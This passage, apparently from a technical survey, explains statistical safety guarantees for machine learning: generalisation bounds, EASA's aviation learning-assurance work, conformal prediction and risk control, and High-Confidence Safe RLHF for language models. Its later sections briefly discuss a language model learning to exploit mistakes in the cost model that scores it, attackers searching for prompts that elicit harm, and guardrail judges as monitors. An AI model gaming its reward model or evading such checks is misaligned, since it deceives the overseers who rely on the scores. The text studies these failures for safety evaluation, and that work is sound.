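The resulting lower bounds on accuracy were 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. The students kept 84 to 97 percent of their teachers' accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues trained a student of the same size by reinforcement learning without a teacher, the bound was 15 percent lower on average. With the smallest standard adapter on the same model, the bound was vacuous at every level of rounding.

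This is a large improvement on a bound of 96.5 percent error. The 51-point gain, however, appears to come from the database task, where the original model got only about 5 percent of the queries right. That task required answers in a strict format, so part of the gain may come from learning the format.

The proof also requires the original model to be independent of the training prompts. Several of the collections, including the general-knowledge test MMLU, were public long before Qwen3.5 appeared in February 2026. If the model's developers trained it on those problems, the original model would already contain some of the answers, and a description length that counts only the later changes would be too short.

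Zhu and colleagues exclude live online tools and other environments that change between training and use. They also leave open whether models with hundreds of billions of parameters would stay accurate after such extreme compression. If users' questions differ from the training prompts, the main bound no longer holds, and the developer needs labelled examples of the new kind. For that case the team proves a second theorem, which does not include the description length because the new examples played no part in training, so only the margin of an ordinary test remains.

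### What a plain test set provides

A developer with 10,000 held-out cases can use Hoeffding's inequality to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error, whatever the size of the network. With an exact binomial bound, the margin for a measured error of 5 percent is about 0.4 points. A generalisation bound calculated from 500,000 training examples would match the 1.2 points only if the model fitted into 26 bytes.

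If Zhu and colleagues had kept 4,096 prompts out of the reasoning models' training and collected 64 answers to each, their second theorem would have given a margin of about 2.4 points, compared with 6 to 11 points from the training-data bound. They could also have applied it to the teachers, which were more accurate than the students that the training-data bound covers.

Defenders of generalisation bounds reply that the bounds use all the data, while a test set takes examples away from training. This should matter most where data are scarce, but the penalty in the bound is also larger there. A hospital with records of 200 patients could reserve half of them for testing and get a margin of about 12 points for a model of any size. A bound computed from training on all 200 would match that margin only if the model's description took up about four bits, enough to distinguish 16 models. However,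 reserving the test set would leave the hospital only 100 records for training, and if it later retrained the model on all 200, the guarantee wouldn't cover the new version. Some of the tightest PAC-Bayes bounds use part of the data to choose the prior, which gives up some of the supposed advantage over a test set.

Generalisation bounds also remain valid however many models the developer tries, while a test set allows only planned retries. However, testing 1,000 planned models on the same 10,000 cases raises the margin only from 1.2 to 2.2 points. In compression terms, picking one of 1,000 models takes about ten bits. Ordinary training takes far more bits because the developer picks among all the models that the parameters can express.

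The better argument for these bounds is scientific, because they can help explain why a network works on new cases, while a test set can only show that it does. In 2016, Zhang and co-authors showed that large networks can fit random labels, so nothing in their structure prevents them from memorising. Compression helps to distinguish memorising from learning a regular pattern. A network that has found a pattern may still work after its developers shrink it drastically, while one that has memorised random answers needs enough bits to store them. Dziugaite and Roy's bound became vacuous when they trained their network on random labels, as it should. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* also presents its loose bounds as evidence of a real link between compression and performance on new data.

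A company deciding whether to release a model learns little from that explanation if it already has a good test result. Vacuous bounds are a convincing reason not to certify large networks from their training data, but they don't explain why a company would have no guarantee at all. A held-out test gives an informative bound for a network of any size, as long as the test cases resemble future use.

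### Aviation, where a regulator asked for bounds

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and their equipment, asked for evidence of this kind, so weak demand cannot explain why the methods are rarely used in aviation. Manufacturers want to use neural networks for tasks such as recognising runways. Conventional software assurance traces each function back to a written requirement, which is hard to do for a network because its behaviour comes largely from its training data.

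In 2019, EASA began a joint project with Daedalean, a Swiss company developing automatic flight software. EASA described their first report, published in 2020, as a major step towards "learning assurance", its term for the evidence that a learning process produced a reliable model. The report used a visual landing system as its example. It set out a W-shaped development process, which adds steps for managing data and training to the standard sequence of design and verification. It also classified the available generalisation bounds.

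A second project, which ended in May 2021, studied a system that detects other aircraft by camera. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes how the process establishes performance guarantees. The developer evaluates a single trained model on reserved data, as in a safety test, and must carefully control any testing of further models on the same data.

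Cima and colleagues add two conditions that a mathematical bound does not cover. The guarantee must still hold after engineers move the network from the development computer to the aircraft's hardware, possibly simplifying it to run faster. The inputs in flight must also fall within the range of conditions identified during development, so Cima and colleagues discuss monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs.

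EASA then commissioned a study of methods that applicants might use to meet its requirements. The study, called the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project, ran for two years under Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists "generalisation guarantee" as one of the project's three main subjects, alongside representative data and robustness.

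In *MLEAP*, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues first compared bounds on small models and then applied them to aviation tasks, including transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage on aircraft from photographs, and a collision avoidance system for drones. They report that the bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks and gave some confidence that test performance would persist, but were inconclusive for deep networks. They also warn that some measures based on the size of a network's weights are negatively correlated with generalisation, so a network that looks better on such a measure may do worse on new data.

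The contractors recommended combining many kinds of evidence, because the bounds rest on assumptions about data quality. This evidence includes hypothesis tests, simulations, analysis of individual errors, and conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to attach error margins to predictions. Belkacem and colleagues also point out that an accuracy of 95 percent does not show how the errors are distributed. For an aircraft, it matters a great deal whether they are scattered or all occur during landing. These are the contractors' conclusions and do not bind EASA.

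EASA nevertheless kept generalisation bounds in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024. It expects applicants to propose the bounds under one objective and verify them on test data under another. A vacuous bound would pass that verification, since no test result can contradict a claimed error rate of at most 210. The practical protection comes from a separate objective, under which the applicant measures the trained model's performance on test data and passes the result to the safety assessment. A developer who changes the data or the training after a poor result may need a new test set.

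The concept paper is guidance rather than law. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which it presents as the basis for a regulatory framework across aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper, extending it to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate without a person present. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA suggested that regulators ask applicants how they verify that a model generalises, but it did not specify a type of bound that would answer the question.

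## Guarantees from held-out data: conformal prediction and risk control

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to adjust a model's output until the error rate is within a chosen limit, whereas a held-out test only measures the error rate. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers for each case, and related methods withhold answers that look unreliable. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s, and it is one of the methods that EASA's contractors recommended.

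The method treats the model as fixed and uses only its outputs. Like a safety test, it therefore works with models of any size, including those that a company has bought and cannot inspect.

### A worked example with ten emails

Suppose that a company uses a model to direct customers' emails to one of four departments. The model gives each department a probability. The company wants a set of departments that contains the right one at least 80 percent of the time, and it has ten emails that staff have sorted and that played no part in training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction, which has four steps:

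1. **Score.** For each of the ten emails, the company subtracts the probability of the correct department from 1. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
2. **Rank.** In order, the scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.62 and 0.85.
3. **Take the quantile.** With n cases and a permitted error rate of α, the company takes the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here 11 × 0.8 is 8.8, so it takes the ninth score, 0.62.
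4. **Output a set.** For a new email, the set contains every department with a probability of at least 1 − 0.62, or 0.38.

If the model assigns a probability of 0.93 to billing, the set contains only billing, and the email can go straight there. If it assigns 0.48 to billing and 0.40 to returns, the set contains both, and a person has to choose.

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that every order of the cases, including the new one, is equally probable. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable. Under this assumption, the new email's score is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the ranking. The set contains the correct department whenever that score is among the lowest nine, which happens with probability 9/11, or about 82 percent.

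The guarantee is valid even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces larger, less useful sets. The number of cases also limits what the company can ask for. At 95 percent, the formula requires the eleventh score, but there are only ten, so the set would have to contain all four departments every time. The company would need at least 19 emails to get smaller sets.

The 82 percent is an average over all samples of ten emails the company might have drawn, so it is not a confidence level. This company's sets have a 38 percent chance of containing the right department less than 80 percent of the time in the long run, and a 5 percent chance of containing it less than 60 percent of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases, which typically keeps the long-run rate between 88 and 92 percent when the target is 90.

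A company that wants a guarantee with a confidence level can choose a stricter threshold. With 1,000 cases, using roughly the 916th score as the threshold instead of the 901st gives 95 percent confidence that long-run coverage is at least 90 percent. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a correction of this kind. It also points out that two systems with the same coverage can differ in how often they defer to a person and how often their firm decisions are wrong, both of which matter to companies.

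### Average coverage and coverage for each group

Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the correct answer. A guarantee of 90 percent applies to all cases together, so it can hide a much lower rate for some of them. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 emails are in English and 100 are in Spanish:

| Emails | Number | Correct department in the set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 850 | 94.4 percent |
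| Spanish | 100 | 50 | 50 percent |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90 percent |

The company has met its target, but the set is wrong half the time for Spanish-speaking customers. Angelopoulos and Bates give a more extreme example, in which the sets are always right for 90% of people and always wrong for the other 10%.

The company can fix this by calibrating separately for each language. It has to know in advance which groups matter and collect calibration cases for each one. With 20 groups and 1,000 cases each, staff would have to sort 20,000 emails. No method can guarantee the same coverage for every possible input without further assumptions, so some differences in coverage will remain within the groups.

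### From sets of answers to other kinds of harm

Many harms are a matter of degree. If a model outlines polyps in pictures of the gut, a doctor wants to know how much of each polyp it misses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to any loss that has a maximum and that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Here, caution means marking more pixels. The developer picks the least cautious setting that satisfies

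(n × average loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss. The formula adds one imaginary case with the worst possible outcome to the n calibration cases, because the next real case could be that bad.

With 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10 percent, the average loss on those images may be as high as 9.91 percent. A safety test that used Hoeffding's inequality at 95 percent confidence would require it to be at most about 6.1 percent. The method allows a loss so close to the limit because its guarantee is weaker, covering only the average over calibration sets. When Angelopoulos and colleagues repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits, the model missed 9.87 percent of polyp pixels on average. The results varied by about 1.1 percentage points between splits, so nearly half of them probably exceeded 10 percent.

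The guarantee can fail completely if more caution sometimes increases the loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof still works for such losses if the algorithm is stable, which roughly means that its choice of setting barely depends on any single case.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids the condition in another way and also provides a confidence level. It starts with a list of settings and, for each one, tests the hypothesis that it is too harmful. The simplest way to allow for many tests is to divide δ among them, as with planned retries of a safety test. For an office choosing among 100 settings of its spam filter, this would lower the binomial threshold from 38 lost messages to 28.

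The office can avoid this by fixing the order of the tests in advance, starting with the most cautious setting, and stopping at the first failure. It can then test each setting at the full 95 percent confidence and use any that passed. If none passes, the method returns no setting, as a Seldonian algorithm would.

### Language models and free text

A set of four departments is easy to list, but a question to a language model has an unlimited number of possible answers. Researchers have therefore changed what they calibrate. The simplest methods either give one answer or decline to answer. Others sample several answers until the collection probably contains a good one, and still others delete doubtful claims from a single answer.

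In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) applied conformal risk control to models that solve mathematics problems within a fixed token budget. They scored each answer by how improbable the model had rated its words, averaging over the most improbable tenth. The system withheld answers that scored above a threshold. They set this threshold with 300 olympiad-level problems and required that the system give a wrong answer to at most 6.5 percent of all problems. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter model on 300 other problems, with a budget of about 4,000 tokens.

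| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the threshold | 29.3 percent | 30.3 percent | 40.4 percent |
| With the threshold | 16.7 percent | 5.8 percent | 77.5 percent |

The threshold removed four fifths of the wrong answers but also more than two fifths of the correct ones. About a quarter of the remaining answers were still wrong, because the limit applies to all problems, not just to the answers a user sees. Chen and Li also tried to certify the error rate among submitted answers at 90 percent confidence. They succeeded in 3 of 72 attempts with this score on these problems, each time for a limit of 30 percent.

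Generating the 300 calibration answers cost about $0.73, and checking a new answer against the threshold takes a tiny fraction of a second. Mathematics problems come with answer keys, but for medical or legal advice, experts would have to judge every calibration answer.

A better score lets the system answer more often under the same risk limit. In *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026), the system had to refuse more than 80 percent of programming tasks to stay within a 20 percent risk limit when it used a standard measure of the model's uncertainty, but only 30 percent when it used the paper's own method.

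If a model's error rate is above the allowed limit, some answers must be withheld, even with a score that perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose that 24 of 100 answers are wrong, and that at most 10 percent of the answers given may be wrong. A system that withheld only wrong answers would still have to withhold about 16. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share of answers withheld as (μ − α) / (1 − α), where μ is the model's error rate without refusals and α is the limit.

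Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, data set, score and error limit, with limits from 5 to 20 percent. Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 of them, and the tightest method certified 80. None of the certified combinations exceeded its limit in the main test. Even the tightest method left about nine tenths of the combinations uncertified, mainly because the models were wrong too often, so conservative statistics explain only a small part of the difficulty for these tasks.

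### When conditions change

Exchangeability fails under distribution shift, and the threshold may then be far too lenient. Chen and Li calibrated a smaller model on an easier set of problems, where it gave so few wrong answers that the method set no threshold. On the olympiad problems, 9.8 percent of its answers were then wrong, above the limit of 6.5 percent.

Kotte calibrated models on one data set and tested them on another, with a 10 percent limit on the error rate among the answers they gave. The models exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each observed error had worked well when conditions changed gradually, but here it did not reduce the number of failures. Before any answers were withheld, the models' error rates on the new data were between 40 and 84 percent, so any valid method would have had to withhold between a third and four fifths of the answers.

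A monitor that received the correct answer to every question, including those whose answers it withheld, stayed within the limit in all 16 cases. Many systems can't get such feedback. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Kotte proves that under arbitrary shift, no method that gets feedback only on the answers it releases can guarantee that it stays within the limit and still release answers.

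The problem is harder for a policy because its actions change the situations it faces later. A more cautious delivery robot may take longer routes and pass more people, so caution can increase the total harm. *Conformal Policy Control* adjusts how far the policy's actions may go, but its theory must allow for cases where expected loss does not fall as the policy becomes more cautious.

### DEPLOY-RL and the decision to use a controller

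Jang and colleagues avoid the problem of feedback by treating a whole policy as one case. Their method, DEPLOY-RL, first runs the policy in a simulator and concentrates on conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe operation. A neural network uses the results to predict the risk that the policy is unsafe, meaning that it fails in more than 5 percent of the conditions in the deployment contract. The method then adds a safety margin, calibrated on 500 other policies, and makes one of three decisions:

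- It certifies the policy for use if the predicted risk plus the margin is at most 5 percent.
- It rejects the policy if the predicted risk alone is above 5 percent.
- Otherwise it defers, and the plant keeps its conventional controller.

DEPLOY-RL guarantees that a randomly drawn policy has at most a 10 percent chance of being both unsafe and certified. In the simulated paper mill and chemical plant, 4.4 percent of the policies it put into use were unsafe, compared with 8.6 percent for the best competing method. It reached a firm decision on 88.6 percent of policies and used about 152 simulated runs per policy, roughly half as many as two of the competing methods.

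These results depend heavily on the contract. The share of unsafe policies rose to 7.2 percent when actual conditions differed from the contract by 10 percent, and to 19.4 percent when they differed by 30 percent. Regular recalibration reduced the latter figure to 9.2 percent.

The guarantee also requires the new policy to be exchangeable with the 500 calibration policies, which Jang and colleagues produced by repeating the training with different settings and random starting points. An engineer would normally train several policies and submit the best one, which Jang and colleagues list as one violation of this assumption. All the experiments together took only about 200 hours on one graphics card, but a plant without an accurate simulator couldn't produce the calibration data.

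Jang and colleagues believe that learned controllers are kept out of plants by missing deployment criteria, not weak performance. They cite no survey of operators to support this, and their own results give a reason to doubt it. PID control, the standard industrial method, had an unsafe rate of 22.3 percent in the same tests, yet plants have used it for decades without a statistical safety certificate. Engineers may trust it because they understand it and know how it fails. A certificate could still help a new kind of controller that lacks this history of use, but it is unlikely to be the only thing missing.

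Some methods certify a single policy from its own recorded runs, without needing hundreds of other policies. Prashant and Easwaran use one in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*. With 1,000 runs and a δ of 0.001, they bounded a simulated four-legged robot's probability of violating its safety constraints between 11 and 41 percent. After further training in situations that were not clearly safe, the range narrowed to between 9 and 18 percent. For a cart balancing a pole, the upper bound fell from 48 to 15 percent. These bounds are informative, but few plants could accept a controller that might fail in 15 percent of runs, and showing that failures are much rarer takes far more data.

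### Use by companies and public bodies

The best-documented use outside research is by *The Washington Post*, which on election night in 2020 published estimates of the votes not yet counted, with ranges calculated by conformal prediction. Stanford News (2021) described the model as the first real-world application of a statistical technique from Stanford. Its developers had begun with local elections in Virginia in 2019 and wanted to show readers how uncertain the early results were. The model was a live product with a large audience rather than a demonstration. However, the places that report first are not a random sample, so exchangeability can hold only approximately.

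In manufacturing, the evidence is weaker. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (Gao, Perathoner and colleagues, 2026) uses five years of records from the German company Merck, where most of the team worked, to predict the quality of a chemical product before production. It uses conformal prediction to check whether the likely range of quality lies within the plant's control limits. The study compares methods on past data, so it is at the first grade of adoption.

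It also shows how data needs and distribution shift can conflict. The plant produced about 1,200 batches in five years, so 1,000 calibration cases would take more than four years of production. In that time, a supplier moved its factory, which affected about 30 percent of the batches. Gao and colleagues found that retraining the prediction model after every five batches worked best, but a conformal guarantee would still require calibration batches that resemble the next one.

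*Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) lists further applications in farming, semiconductor production and recycling, and concludes that the method has proved its value to industry. However, the works it cites are research papers, which do not establish that any company relies on the method every day. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, has published a design for a system that financial companies could use to track the size of prediction sets and send doubtful cases to a person. The design suggests that Amazon expects some demand, but it is not evidence that any bank runs such a system.

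## Applying a safety test to large language models

In principle, a developer can run a safety test on a language model of any size. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to do this. Most of the team worked at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and Thomas was one of its two senior researchers. Their method, High-Confidence Safe RLHF, adds the split-and-test procedure of Seldonian algorithms to Safe RLHF, which trains a language model to be helpful under a limit on average harm.

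### How High-Confidence Safe RLHF works

The method has four steps:

1. As in Safe RLHF, the developer trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness on people's comparisons of answers.
2. The developer splits the available prompts into a training part and a reserved part.
3. Training maximises the reward while a multiplier enforces a deliberately pessimistic limit on the cost.
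4. The trained model answers every reserved prompt and the cost model scores the answers. If a t-test puts the average cost within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

The cost model, C, gives each answer a number. Training adjusts these numbers so that the probability of people judging answer A more harmful than answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(C(B) − C(A)))

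For example, if A scores two points higher than B, the formula predicts that people will call A the more harmful answer 88 percent of the time.

The safety test approves the model if

C̄ + t × s/√m ≤ τ

where C̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the m reserved scores, τ is the limit, and t is about 1.28 for 90 percent confidence. With 4,000 reserved prompts, the average has to be below the limit by only 0.02 standard deviations.

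The limit in training has the same form but a much larger margin. The algorithm estimates the average from a small batch of answers at a time, so the estimate is noisy. It also adjusts the model many times on the same prompts, which makes the model look safer than it is. Chittepu and colleagues therefore multiplied the usual margin for the batch by four and added twice the margin of the coming test. With a batch of 128 answers, the total is about half a standard deviation, or roughly 25 times the test's margin.

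### What the experiments showed

The team trained three open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters (Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B). To check the guarantee, they repeated the whole procedure 30 times on the smallest model, each time with 1,000 resampled training prompts and a δ of 0.1. None of the 30 resulting models exceeded the limit on a large held-out set. With no failures in 30 trials, the failure rate is at most about 9.5 percent at 95 percent confidence, just inside the 10 percent that δ permits.

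However, all 30 candidates also passed the safety test, so the trials could not show how well the test detects a bad candidate. The wide margin in training was probably the only reason they all passed.

In a second experiment, the team trained Llama 3.2-3B on 72,000 prompts, reserved 4,000 for the test and tried five limits on the average cost. The table shows whether the resulting model stayed within each limit on a large held-out set.

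| Limit on average cost | Safe RLHF | High-Confidence Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes |
| −4 | yes | yes |
| −7 | yes | yes |
| −9 | no | yes |
| −12 | no | yes |

Each entry comes from a single run, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this is too few to establish a failure rate. A developer using Safe RLHF might have met the last two limits by aiming for a lower cost, but would not have known in advance how much lower to aim.

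They also asked another language model, GPT-4o mini, to compare the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts.

| Model and criterion | High-Confidence Safe RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |

The advantage in helpfulness is unlikely to be due to chance. The advantage in harmlessness, which the method is meant to improve, falls just short of significance at the usual 5 percent level for either model alone. There is no sign that the stricter limit made these models less helpful.

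### A learned score in place of harm

The guarantee covers the average score from the cost model, which may differ from the harm that the answers would do. In this version of the method, the cost model learned only from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Adding ten points to both scores would leave every prediction unchanged, so the comparisons cannot determine which score separates harmless answers from harmful ones. Chittepu and colleagues nevertheless treat zero as the boundary. The original Safe RLHF had extra training terms that pushed the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. The new version left these terms out, although they would be easy to restore.

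*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that those terms may not be enough. Ten answers to a prompt provide ten labels of "harmful" or "harmless" but 45 possible comparisons, so the comparisons dominate the training. When a comparison pairs two harmless answers, the cost model has to score one of them as worse, which can push that answer over the boundary into "harmful". In one of the paper's examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the answer recommends calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model scored this answer as unsafe, apparently because the model reacted to keywords.

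Pandit and colleagues trained a classifier on the labels alone, and it agreed with human judgements about 92 percent of the time. The word "certifiable" in their title refers to a theorem that, when training uses a large enough fixed penalty, the best possible solution exceeds the limit on average cost by no more than a chosen amount. The theorem gives no confidence level, and in practice they used a moderate penalty without checking whether it met the theorem's condition.

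A more serious problem is that High-Confidence Safe RLHF uses the same cost model for training and for the test. The test therefore cannot reveal mistakes in the cost model that the language model learned to exploit. Adding more reserved prompts would only make the estimate of the cost model's scores more precise. A developer can correct this flaw in the published method by having people judge the answers to the reserved prompts, and the guarantee would then cover harm as those people see it.

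Human judgements are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to use an automatic judge without trusting it completely. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) estimate the judge's error rates from a small set of human-labelled answers, then adjust the pass mark for a much larger set that only the judge has labelled.

Suppose that at most 5 percent of answers may be harmful, and that the judge flags 90 percent of harmful answers and 4 percent of harmless ones. The judge would flag 8.3 percent of the answers from a model exactly at the limit. With 1,000 human labels and 10,000 from the judge, uncertainty about the error rates lowers the pass mark to about 7.1 percent. A model whose true rate of harmful answers is 2 percent would pass about 97 percent of the time.

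However, an exact binomial test on the 1,000 human labels alone would approve the same model more than 99.9 percent of the time. The judge does worse because its false alarms far outnumber the few real failures. According to Feng and colleagues' formula, this judge would improve on the human labels only if its false-alarm rate were below about 0.5 percent. Their simulations used a much looser limit of 25 percent, which makes it easier for a judge to help. The theorem is also approximate, since the chance of approving a bad model can exceed the chosen level by an amount that shrinks as the data grow. Feng and colleagues warn that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare.

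Uncorrected judge scores can be badly misleading. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) compared five language-model systems on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare models. They used GPT-5's ratings of answer quality as the true values. When they calculated 95 percent intervals from the raw scores of a cheap judge, the intervals missed the true value in all 50 runs. After they calibrated the judge against a small sample of GPT-5's ratings, about 95 percent of the intervals contained it. The calibration worked for ordinary systems but failed for one that they had deliberately made unhelpful. They recommend checking the calibration for each new system, which seems especially important for a model that has been trained against the judge.

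Another approach is to certify the judge. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) does this for five guardrail models, which flag unsafe prompts or answers and have up to 8 billion parameters. As in the bounds for reasoning models, the description of the changes made to each model is kept very short. On about 300,000 labelled examples, the paper proves with 95 percent confidence that the judges' error rates are at most 17 to 23 percent, depending on the model. The bounds for standard adapters were vacuous. Without a correction like that of Feng and colleagues, however, a judge that may be wrong about one answer in six cannot be used to show that fewer than one answer in a hundred is harmful. The certificate also lapses if the developer changes the monitored model, its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives) or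 the mix of user prompts.

### Averages and severe cases

An average can hide severe harm. If 98 of 100 answers have a harm score of −10 and the other two score +40, the average is −9, and the model easily passes a test with a limit of zero. The problem comes from limiting the average, and the general guarantee of Thomas and colleagues allows limits on other quantities.

The simplest approach is to count harmful answers. With 4,000 prompts reserved for the test and a limit of 1 percent harmful answers, an exact binomial test at 90 percent confidence would approve a model that gave up to 31. Training could still use the average score, which is easier to optimise. A count gives an insult the same weight as instructions for a weapon, so the developer would need separate limits for the most serious kinds of harm.

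Counting would also remove the need for the t-test, which assumes that the sample average is approximately normally distributed. This assumption is usually reasonable with 4,000 scores, but it can fail if most of the harm comes from very rare answers with enormous scores. If such an answer occurs once in 10,000 answers, about two-thirds of samples of 4,000 will contain none, and in those samples both the average and the standard deviation will be too low.

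Chittepu and colleagues give Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative for scores with a known range. With 4,000 prompts, its margin is 1.7 percent of the range, or about one point if scores run from −30 to 30. Language models can easily produce thousands of test answers, so neither the normality assumption nor conservative statistics is a major obstacle here.

Some of the same group later replaced the average cost in training with the whole distribution of costs. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares this distribution with that of the model before this stage of training, and lets the developer give extra weight to the worst answers. With a 3-billion-parameter model, a version that counted only the high-cost end produced safe answers 97 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for Safe RLHF. Its average cost was slightly higher, but its worst answers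 were less harmful.

Those figures again come from the cost model used in training. When GPT-4o mini compared answers to a separate set of attack prompts, the new version won 29 percent of the comparisons, lost 25 percent and tied the rest, so most of its advantage disappeared. The method also has no safety test on reserved prompts. It limits a more suitable quantity than the 2025 method does, but it provides no confidence level for that limit.

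A limit on the worst cases may also be hard to meet. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) tested this on simulated robots. Safe runs were common and earned high rewards in the locomotion tasks, but in the navigation tasks they either earned little reward or were too rare to improve safety in the worst tenth of runs. A language model can always be safe by refusing to answer, so the corresponding drawback would be refusals of harmless requests.

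### New prompts and attackers

The proof assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the reserved ones. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this may not last, because a kind of harmful prompt that was rare in training may become common, or users may rephrase their requests to avoid detection.

Even a change of prompt format can push a system's error rate above its intended limit. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a system that answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, set to keep its error rate below 10 percent. Switching to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised the error rate to 20.3 percent. Recalibrating with the new prompt lowered it to 6.7 percent and needed only a few hundred labelled examples.

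The size of the effect is hard to predict. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) set thresholds for five models on one collection of questions and applied them to another. The error rates exceeded the 20 percent limit by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Every evaluation on past data has this weakness. If the change is gradual or the developer causes it, a new test solves the problem, provided the developer notices the change and can label new examples.

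Attackers are harder to deal with because they search for prompts that work. If one attack prompt in 1,000 succeeded, the model would look very safe in most tests, but someone who tried 1,000 such prompts at random would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and a skilled attacker would do better. Passing a test on sampled prompts shows that failures are uncommon among prompts of that kind, but attackers may still find them easily.

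One response is to include attacks in the test. *Lumos* (2025) lets a developer define a distribution of prompts designed to elicit harm, draws a random sample from it and calculates an exact binomial interval for the share of safe answers. *BEAVER* (2025) first bounds the probability of a bad output for each sampled prompt, then combines the results into a statistical guarantee for the whole distribution. The paper applies this method to models as large as Llama-3.3-70B. In a test of secure programming, it could show only that this model met the standard on at least 46 percent of prompts. These guarantees hold only for the stated distribution, so they do not cover attacks that nobody has thought of.

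Defences can work against attacks that their designers did not train on. Chen and colleagues learned their boundary between safe and unsafe activations from examples of the three most effective attack methods for each model. The defence reduced the average attack success rate across nine methods. This is encouraging, but they give no confidence level, and a new attack may differ from all nine.

High-Confidence Safe RLHF also tests only one answer per prompt, but an attacker can send the same prompt repeatedly. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) addresses this by predicting a minimum number of answers that a model will give to a prompt before an unsafe one appears, and aims to be right 90 percent of the time. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) steers the model towards harmful answers and uses them to prove a minimum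 probability of harm. Ordinary sampling usually finds no harmful answer from a well-trained model, so the minimum it can prove is zero.

### Reusing the test prompts

Developers often revise language models, and running every version on the same test prompts is convenient. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that repeatedly adjusting to a fixed test set can produce good scores on those examples and poor results elsewhere. It recommends replacing some of the examples periodically.

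Any fixed test set has this problem, but it is easier to solve for language models than for hospitals or factories. The reserved data in High-Confidence Safe RLHF consist only of prompts, because the model writes the answers and the cost model scores them. A company with many users could cheaply collect 4,000 new prompts for each version. Testing every version on new prompts would be much more expensive if people had to judge the answers.

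A company can also reuse prompts if it controls what the developers learn from each test. Suppose it plans to test 50 versions on the same 4,000 prompts and wants 90 percent confidence in all the results together. If the results do not influence later versions, the company can divide δ by 50, which raises the Hoeffding margin from 1.7 to 2.8 percent of the score range.

In practice, developers respond to the results. If they learn only whether each version passed or failed, 50 results can lead them to at most about 2⁵⁰ different versions. Dividing δ by that number gives a valid guarantee for whichever versions they build, and the margin is still only 6.8 percent of the range. The calculation no longer works if the developers read the failed answers and train the model to avoid them, because they then learn far more than one bit per test. Reading the failures is also the most useful way to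 improve a model, so a developer could use one set of prompts to find problems and keep another for the final test.

### Long answers and agents

Importance weights are practically useless for long answers because every token counts as a separate decision, and the weight multiplies the probability ratios of all the tokens. If the squared ratio averages 1.01 per token, the squared weight of a 1,000-token answer averages about 21,000.

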